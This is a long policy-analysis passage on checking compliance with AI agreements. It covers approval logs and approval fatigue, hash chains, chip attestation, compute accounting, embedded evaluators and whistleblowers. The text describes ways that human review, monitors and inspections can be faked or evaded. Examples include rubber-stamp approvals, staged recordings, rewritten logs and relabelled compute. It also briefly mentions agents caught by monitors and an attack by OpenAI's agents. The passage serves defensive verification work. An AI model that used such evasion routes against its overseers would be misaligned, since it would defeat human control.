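The results may not show whether humans reviewed the decisions either. In the earlier insurance example, full human review cuts the share of wrong decisions from 2% to 1%. A competitor that reviews nothing but has a better model could also get 1% wrong. Even if both insurers had the same model, a regulator who rechecked 100 claims from each would expect to find one mistake at the first insurer and two at the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

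### Two complete approval logs

An inspector could ask for the approval logs. Suppose a reviewer at one company approves 400 of an AI system's actions in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. A reviewer at another company approves 20 and spends 24 minutes on each. Both logs show that a person approved every action, so both companies comply with an agreement that requires only human approval.

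In 72 seconds, a reviewer can easily check that an AI agent has saved a file in the right folder, but can't properly judge a change to the code that trains a new model. For comparison, court staff typically spend about four minutes on a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). At that pace, one person can finish 120 cases in eight hours, and 400 would take almost 27 hours.

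An inspector can therefore catch the most obvious shams if she knows how many actions there were, how many reviewers the company employs and how long a proper review takes. But she can't conclude that the slower reviewer did a good job. He may have spent the 24 minutes answering email, or he may not understand the code. A company that expects this test can also tell its staff to wait before they click.

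A reviewer who rejects almost nothing may be careless or may just have a very good AI system to review, so counting rejections doesn't reliably show whether a human is in control. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many of them click by reflex, though it also thinks most of the commands are safe. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, which in a log of 400 commands is only four fewer approvals than someone who reads nothing would give.

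When Claude presents a plan for approval before it starts work, users reject 39% of the plans. An agreement that required human approval of a few plans might therefore lead to more real review than one that required approval of every step.

### How well people catch AI errors

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so engineers protecting their own work may do better. The decline over a session still fits what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls "approval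 fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention.

Reviewers can also miss errors while they are actively checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and remained confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread the evidence. The researchers tracked gaze, clicks and heart rate, which is much more data than an inspector could expect to have, and they still caution that activity does not prove that a person is evaluating the code.

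A clearer display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A company could therefore weaken its review without changing its written policy, by making reviewers fill out a long form whenever they click "reject".

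Expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but it doesn't always prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures trust in supposed AI advice, not the safety of any product.

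Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias (relying too much on a machine's advice) and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine did the same, and the bias they found was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about. In the randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. They caught most of them, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall.

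Human review can therefore be valuable, which is one reason to want an agreement that protects it. But its value depends on who the reviewers are, what they know and whether they care about the result, and an approval log records none of this. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people lose the skills they need for oversight as they rely on AI. A company with excellent reviewers when it signs an agreement might have poor ones two years later, even with the same staff and rules.

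### What outsiders cannot see

Much of the important delegation to AI happens inside a developer's own offices. Suppose a team leader who used to choose the overnight experiments now lets AI agents choose them. The building, the chips and the products stay the same, so the change is hard to see from outside.

The developer's own managers may not know how much control they have lost. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can follow and people start approving actions by reflex long before anything visibly fails. A developer could then sincerely report that humans are in control when they no longer are.

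Even an inspector who gets inside a company sees only how it works that day. A Claude Code user can switch from approving each action to automatic checking by pressing two keys. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, so customers who had never chosen a setting could be moved to it. A developer could just as easily require approval during an inspection and drop the requirement afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) points out that a state could do the same with military software, and that changing software is much faster than building missiles.

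The parties would also have to agree on what to measure. Anthropic's disclosure that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Suppose an AI system writes the code for 90 of a team's 100 experiments, designs 30 of them and launches 10 without asking anyone. AI's share of the work is 90%, 30% or 10%, depending on what one counts. If an agreement limited "the share of work led by AI" to 50%, the team and a rival could honestly disagree about whether the team had complied.

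Usage data have the same problem, because oversight falls as users gain experience if it is measured by approvals but rises if it is measured by interruptions. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and users give it more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt it more often.

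### Proving that a person ordered an attack

Diplomats have dealt with this problem longest in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, finds that more than a decade of talks has made limited progress and that states still disagree over how to define these weapons. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Altmann (2024) reports that more than 100 states have called for a binding treaty and 10 oppose one. He proposes a treaty that would let states keep remotely controlled drones as long as a person controlled every attack, which would make it an oversight agreement.

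An autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely controlled one, and Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that autonomy may be "just a setting". Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, concede that inspectors could hardly ever prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They propose to check after an attack whether a person ordered it:

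1. The control console records what the operator saw, the commands and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander may each also need a physical key that identifies them.
2. A computer turns this recording into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed even one bit of the recording. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash and the time of the command.
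3. A glass box on the weapon records when it fired and receives the code from the console. If the weapon fired before the command, the command can't have caused the attack.
4. International inspectors regularly collect the hashes. The state keeps the recordings, and nobody can reconstruct them from the hashes.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the inspectors ask for the recording and check that it matches the hash.

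Altmann's 2024 version adds random checks and would let a state wait months before handing over a recording, so that the recording no longer helps an enemy. He expects the cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote attacks.

The hash proves that nobody changed the recording later, but the recording could still have been staged. A state could film an operator pressing a disconnected button while a computer chose the target. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

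The recording also can't show that the operator thought about the decision. Someone who approves every target within two seconds still leaves a complete record. Gubrud and Altmann therefore want commanders to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if they don't. Investigators could at least use the recording to check whether that information was on the screen.

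A state might also attack with weapons it never registered. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, swarms too large for human operators to coordinate, and captured drones that have no way to receive commands. Each clue has limits, since a large group of drones may be following programmed routes, and military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data.

Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, doubts that any ban on autonomous weapons could work. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, Kendall (2026) argues that if states may automate everything except the final decision to fire, cheating is "simplicity itself", because they only need to let the software make that decision too. Preventing this would take detailed design information and inspections so intrusive that states would refuse them. He would rather hold people responsible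 for unlawful attacks, whatever weapons they use.

Kendall is probably right that nobody can rule out a hidden autonomous mode, and Gubrud and Altmann agree. His objection is weaker against the records they propose, which are meant to show whether such a mode was used, not whether it exists. But a state that expects to lose a war without autonomous weapons could use them and refuse to hand over the records.

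Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would also be harder to apply to a company than to an army. An attack happens at a particular time and place, often with witnesses, so inspectors know which recording to request. When an AI system at a developer chooses the next experiment or approves a code change, nobody outside the company knows there was a decision to ask about.

### Why chips are easier to check

A pace agreement that caps computing power would be much easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and the largest data centres draw too much power to hide easily. A company that drops human review, however, can keep the same chips and use the same amount of electricity. It might need fewer reviewers, but it could keep them on the payroll and have them sign without reading.

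When states couldn't easily check the thing that worried them, they often limited something easier to observe. Scharre and Lamberth point out that several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, even though the real concern was nuclear warheads, because checking what each missile carried would have been harder. Similarly, a cap on computing power can stand in for a limit on AI capability. Scharre and Lamberth also suggest regulating the observable behavior of military AI, such as how an autonomous ship acts near other vessels. They concede that this wouldn't work for AI in nuclear command, which an adversary can't observe.

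AI research is harder to check than large training runs, but it still needs some chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could enforce one kind of pace agreement, a ban on research that makes AI more capable. Only chips and data centres leave a notable physical footprint, and it can be small. Developers created about half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project to reach the frontier would probably need more chips and be easier to find.

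Scher lists 28 possible measures, a few of which help to prevent violations more than to detect them.

| What the measures target | Examples | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants | AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes |
| Known developers | Resident auditors, AI systems that check code, signed statements from employees | Inspectors must know that they are seeing all the code, and signed statements won't stop a competent cheat |
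| Registered chips | Reviews of training methods, monitoring of what models are working on | Unregistered chips remain invisible |
| The spread of dangerous models and methods | Limits on AI that can do AI research, better protection of model weights and algorithms | Companies probably can't keep out a well-resourced state |

Some of these measures have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has had full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects, and automated checks the best way to monitor known developers.

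According to Scher, automating research makes it harder to monitor in some ways and easier in others. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on ordinary computers. But people have fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring humans. An inspector could have software read everything an AI system doing research writes, which few human scientists would tolerate.

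Automation could do the most damage to the measures that depend on people. A secret project currently needs both chips and experts, and Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Once AI systems can do the research, the project would need only chips, and it would have few or no employees who could report it or talk to an inspector. A ceiling on AI R&D automation could therefore make a pace agreement easier to enforce by keeping people involved who might reveal a breach, but the ceiling is itself hard to verify.

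The employees of known developers may be even more important for an oversight agreement. Scher's automated checks are meant to detect forbidden research, but under an oversight agreement the research may be entirely legal, and what matters is who approved it. Reviewers know whether they read the code, which can't be determined from the code itself.

### Would imperfect checks be enough?

An agreement can work even if some breaches go undetected. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann aim only to make sure that no state finds the uncertain military benefits of cheating worth the risk of getting caught. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 20 points would deter a developer even if the chance of detection were only slightly above 10%.

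The more often a company cheats, the more chances inspectors have to catch it. If it fakes human review of 100 decisions and inspectors examine a random 1% of all its decisions, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one of the fakes. But if they recognise only one in five of the fakes they examine, their chance of catching the company falls to 18%. Better evidence about each decision can therefore matter as much as more inspections.

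Some agreements work without verification. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which contain no compliance measures. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because Scharre and Lamberth observe that most successful bans cover weapons that aren't particularly effective. A developer, by contrast, could gain a great deal by dropping human review.

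The parties could improve their chances by choosing terms that are easier to observe. They could limit how many actions one person may approve in a day, which inspectors could check by comparing the number of approvals with the number of reviewers. They could also let inspectors plant errors among the real decisions and require reviewers to catch, say, 80% of them, a standard Anthropic's testers would have missed by a wide margin. Planted errors test the review itself, and they give reviewers a reason to read every decision if they know any of them might be a test. But a company could still cheat if it found out which errors were planted.

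Terms that are easy to check can be expensive to follow. If reviewing each action took four minutes, a company whose AI agents take 100,000 actions a day would need more than 800 reviewers. It would probably refuse to sign, or sign and look for a way around the rule. Strict approval is more realistic for a short list of major decisions that only people may make. These are rare enough for people to examine properly, and some, like the release of a model, are visible from outside, so inspectors would know when to ask for the approval record.

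## What can logs, disclosures and attestations show about a rival's use of automation?

A developer's own published figures on how much it delegates to AI are the easiest evidence to get but the weakest, because outsiders have to take the company's word for them. A rival has more reason to believe a claim if making a false one is illegal, if the company can't alter its records, or if outsiders can check for themselves. Most of these methods show what machines did, but few can show whether a person was really in charge.

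### What developers publish about themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (no human). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

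IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Anthropic used its own product to assess that product's role. An old task list can also exaggerate automation if Claude takes over the listed tasks while people move on to new ones. Anthropic compared its list with one from January and found no growth in entirely new human tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*.

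The index doesn't measure how well people supervise, so a company with only nominal review could report the same 26%. Anthropic's figures on monitoring are more useful. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August, and an automated monitor checked every action before it happened. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Engineers also review agents' work as part of their jobs, so human review isn't limited to these 50 cases. Still, the figures suggest that Anthropic relies mainly on other AI systems to catch misbehaving agents.

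Other developers have disclosed different kinds of information. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Google's chief executive told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed.

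Nobody can rank the three companies from these statements. Anthropic's figure is a share of research work, while OpenAI's milestone describes what a system can do. OpenAI could use its intern for 1% of its research or half of it. Google's old figure counts code, including code for products unrelated to AI research.

Even within one company, the amount of code written is a poor measure of research output. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He estimates that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic,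 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so a competitor would gain most by dropping that review.

Anthropic offers its three measures (AI's role in research, the oversight of agents, and the division of computing power) as a way for outsiders to follow progress. It has also suggested that governments could require such transparency from all developers. A shared scale would make the figures comparable only if developers also used the same list of tasks and the same grader, and each developer would still choose which records to count.

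A published argument can also be weak even if all its numbers are correct. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its wording and how Anthropic interpreted the answers.

### When the law requires disclosure

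California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) makes it riskier to publish a false account. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and use outside assessors. They must also send the state summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. A materially false or misleading statement about these matters can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. At its reported revenue in May, Anthropic took in that much about every 12 minutes, so the harm to its reputation would probably deter it more than the fine.

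New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents. It goes further than California's law by allowing the European Commission to demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary.

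These duties concern dangers and incidents, and none requires a developer to report what share of decisions it leaves to AI. A company could stop reviewing the research its AI systems do and have little to disclose until something went wrong. Lawmakers could fairly easily require that figure in the reports developers already have to file, but officials would then need a way to check it.

### A log that nobody can rewrite

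A developer's rivals may fear that it will alter its log of human approvals in its own favor before an inspection. A hash chain prevents this. Gubrud and Altmann propose protecting recordings of military attacks with hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. In a hash chain, each new code is calculated from both the new entry and the previous code.

In a toy version, each day's code is the last two digits of 7 times the previous code plus the number of approvals that day. The chain starts at 11.

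| Day | Approvals | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 7 × 11 + 20 = 97 | 97 |
| Tuesday | 35 | 7 × 97 + 35 = 714 | 14 |
| Wednesday | 28 | 7 × 14 + 28 = 126 | 26 |

On Wednesday evening, the developer gives the inspector only the number 26. If the developer later changes Monday's 20 to 40, the codes become 17, 54 and 06. When the inspector asks for the log and repeats the calculation, she gets 06 instead of 26 and knows that someone has altered an entry.

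The toy version is easy to cheat. If the developer also changes Tuesday's 35 to 95, Tuesday's code returns to 14 and Wednesday's to 26. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second log that produces the same code. A developer that keeps the codes to itself until the inspection can still rewrite the whole log and calculate new codes. If it hands over a code every hour, it has only an hour to change each entry.

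An unaltered log can still be incomplete. If AI made 50 changes on Tuesday and the developer recorded only 35, every code would still match, because the chain shows only whether the log was altered after it was written. To find missing entries, an inspector needs a second record from which the developer can't easily omit changes. She could check whether every change in the current version of the software has an entry in the log. The developer could also install a gate, a program that refuses to put any change into use without a logged approval, but the inspector would need to know that the gate was running.

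### What a chip can prove

Hardware attestation can answer that question. It usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the program it loads.
3. The inspector sends the chip a random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old answer.
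4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with its secret key.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program the parties approved.

If everything matches, a genuine chip has loaded exactly that program. In the example, the inspector knows that the gate was running and that no change could pass through it without a reviewer's digital signature. She doesn't know whether the reviewer read the change, or whether the developer was doing the same research on other machines without the gate.

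She also has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that if a chip attests to its own location, anyone who extracted its secret key could fake that location. They also consider Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which can hide a running program and its data even from the machine's owner. Two countries could use it to test a model with code they had both approved, without either seeing the other's secrets. They expected simple versions soon but doubted that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

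Chip suppliers are a further problem for states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges and say that countries may have to replace insecure chips. Two American developers that both buy from Nvidia could probably accept its keys. China has much less reason to trust an American company, and the United States would be just as wary of a chip from Huawei.

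### Where the computing power went

Attestation covers only the chips that take part in it. In compute accounting, a data centre registers what its chips did and a verifier checks the register. Together they then show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a breach.

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the developer declares 4 million for serving customers, 1.6 million for training and 1.3 million for experiments, and the verifier accepts all three figures. That leaves 0.3 million unaccounted for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Such a run would take about 0.7 million chip-hours at the H100 speed assumed earlier, so one month's gap is too small to hide it. But three months' gaps add up to 0.9 million, which is enough, and a verifier who judged each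 month separately would miss this.

Checking the register is the difficult part. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but they call such a facility "a tall order". Baker and colleagues also consider power meters, which help estimate the chips' total work, and network taps, which record the data passing between chips. Checking gets harder every year because better algorithms reduce the number of chip-hours a forbidden model needs.

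Scher and Thiergart see promise in limiting the connections between chips instead. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to the outside. The chips can still answer users' questions, because text requires sending little data, but they can't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the building but wouldn't need to see any code.

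Accounting by type of work is most useful for a pace agreement that limits training. It helps less with a ceiling on AI R&D automation, because an AI agent designing experiments uses chips in much the same way as one answering customers. To tell them apart, the verifier would have to know who sent each request and why. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may need to cover the everyday running of models as well as training, which they call difficult because the verifier would have to know about every running copy.

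Anthropic has published one breakdown, by purpose, of the computing power it uses for AI research and development. In a sample week in July, 6% went to safety work, and the share was about 12% for research that AI carried out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power. A rival could also raise its safety percentage just by relabelling some experiments, and a power meter would not detect the change.

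### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who works at a developer for months can ask what an experiment was for and who decided to run it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst dangers arise while the company is still training the model or using it internally. Those dangers also depend on the company's procedures, which testing a model can't reveal. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do such work itself, but the July attack by OpenAI's agents did happen long before any release.

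Amodei promised in September that evaluators would have lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. The two companies have since set up considerably different arrangements. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describe OpenAI's terms.

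| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | What it needs to study whether models subvert their training or controls |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with staff it has not pre-approved |
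| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work |

Anthropic gives METR its most generous terms. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, has a narrower task and needs approval to publish. OpenAI has also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks, which include examining alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

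Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. He is right on these terms, because an employee who couldn't read the company's messages or talk freely to colleagues would struggle to do an ordinary job there.

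Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to the promise, but it is small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get teams of examiners. The developers also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

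A separate investigation by METR best shows what deep access can reveal. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks up to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Employees in informal polls put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with private data that the report's readers couldn't see, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring",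 according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR found that people still directed the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. This finding doesn't show how carefully people check the research. Embedded evaluators could find out by comparing approvals with the code, planting errors and talking to reviewers in private. ITPro's list of tasks for OpenAI's assessors doesn't include any of these checks.

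METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two companies made an agreement, METR could apply the same test of human review at both. Each company could then learn whether the other was complying, without seeing the other's files. METR would first need similar access at both.

### Employees who report a breach

Whistleblower programmes give employees who know about a breach, such as sham review, a safe way to report it and a reason to do so. Baker and colleagues favour narrow programmes in which employees report to an official body rather than the public. They consider these programmes simple, familiar and ready to use, but say they may not work, because success depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are.

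If each person who knows about a scheme has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a scheme involving 20 people has a 64% chance of being reported, and one involving three people has a 14% chance. Whistleblowing therefore becomes less likely to expose a scheme as AI replaces staff who would have known about it. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because loyalty spreads within a team.

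California's law protects employees who assess safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. But the law might not protect an employee who reported only that her company had broken a private agreement on human review. The parties to such an agreement could fill this gap by promising in it not to punish anyone who reports a breach.

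### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They propose six layers of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

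Combining methods can greatly improve detection. If three methods each miss 40% of breaches, and their failures are unrelated, only 6.4% of breaches escape all three. But real failures are often related. For example, a state that controls a data centre, its staff and the local police can interfere with several methods at once.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* and Scher and Thiergart's report largely agree on which methods are ready. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately if the owners let them in. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology either, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, though Baker and colleagues are less certain. Baker and colleagues say that determined states could get around the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Researchers need, for example, better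 ways to spot data designed to fool a rerun, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and hostile testing of every proposal. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they describe need years of work, but they are still optimistic because physical access can often replace missing technology.

Both reports are mostly about pace agreements, or rules on which models a country may train and use. Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Dropping review takes no extra chips, so for an oversight agreement the three technical layers can do little more than confirm that a gate or a log was in place. Evidence of whether review actually happened has to come from people.

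### Protecting trade secrets

Developers object that these checks would reveal their best ideas to competitors. Reuters, in an article carried by NDTV, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that the information developers most want to protect is often what evaluators need to judge a danger. In METR's investigation, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This is a serious argument, since an agreement on pace would defeat its own purpose if every party learned from its inspections how to speed up. But METR says that removing the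 evidence means the public has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

Several designs reduce the conflict. A hash commits a developer to a record without revealing it. A program running under confidential computing can examine secret code and report only whether it passed. Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and compares the chip's memory with what the developer declared. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

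Oversight agreements have an advantage here, because an inspector can check how long a reviewer spent on a change, and whether he caught a planted error, without publishing the change. She would have to see some code to plant convincing errors, but the other parties would need only the results. The objection is therefore stronger against public disclosure than against inspection by a body that reports a few agreed figures. Such a body would know a great deal about every developer, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power. They suggest restricting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

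| Instrument | What it can show | Whom one must trust | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published measures | How a developer describes its own automation | The developer | Anything the developer leaves out |
| Disclosure laws | Declared risks and incidents, with a penalty for false statements | The developer and the regulator | Delegation that has not yet caused trouble |
| Tamper-evident log | That nobody has changed the record since handing over the code | Whoever made the entries | Missing entries, and approvals without reading |
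| Hardware attestation | That a particular program ran on a particular chip | The chip's manufacturer | Other machines, and the reviewer's attention |
| Compute accounting | That too little computing power is left for a forbidden training run | Whoever checks the register and the sensors | Hidden chips, and who made a decision |
| Embedded evaluators | How a developer works in practice, including real review if they test for it | The evaluators, and the developer that admits them | Whatever lies outside their access or time |
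| Whistleblowers | Deliberate breaches, including sham review | The employees, and the body that protects them | Breaches that few people know about or nobody reports |

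## How quickly must a breach be found and answered?

Finding a breach helps the other parties only if they can still do something about it. The response window is the time they have before the breach gives the violator a decisive advantage. If a rival needs 12 months of secret work to gain that advantage and inspectors discover the work in month 3, the other parties have nine months to respond. If inspectors discover it in month 14, it is too late to respond, however good the evidence is.

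Discovering a breach in time isn't enough to deter cheating. Ikle argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that a state tempted to evade a treaty is deterred only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. The other parties therefore need a response that would hurt the violator and that they would actually carry out.

### A pause as a game between two countries

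In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan combines the speed, cost and credibility of a response in a model of a pace agreement. Two countries, a leader and a follower, can each pause or advance AI development. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. They split control equally, unless one advances unanswered and takes all of it. A catastrophe destroys both values, and its probability is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

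Each country can end up with one of four payoffs:

- **C, cooperation:** both pause, and each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- **T, breakout:** it advances while the other pauses, and gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- **R, race:** both advance, and each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
- **S, waiting:** it pauses while the other advances, and gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, since advancing pays better whatever the other country does. Monitoring changes the game:

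1. The leader proposes a monitoring intensity, *m*, which is the rate per month at which inspectors would discover a secret advance. If the follower refuses, the two countries race and each gets 1.0.
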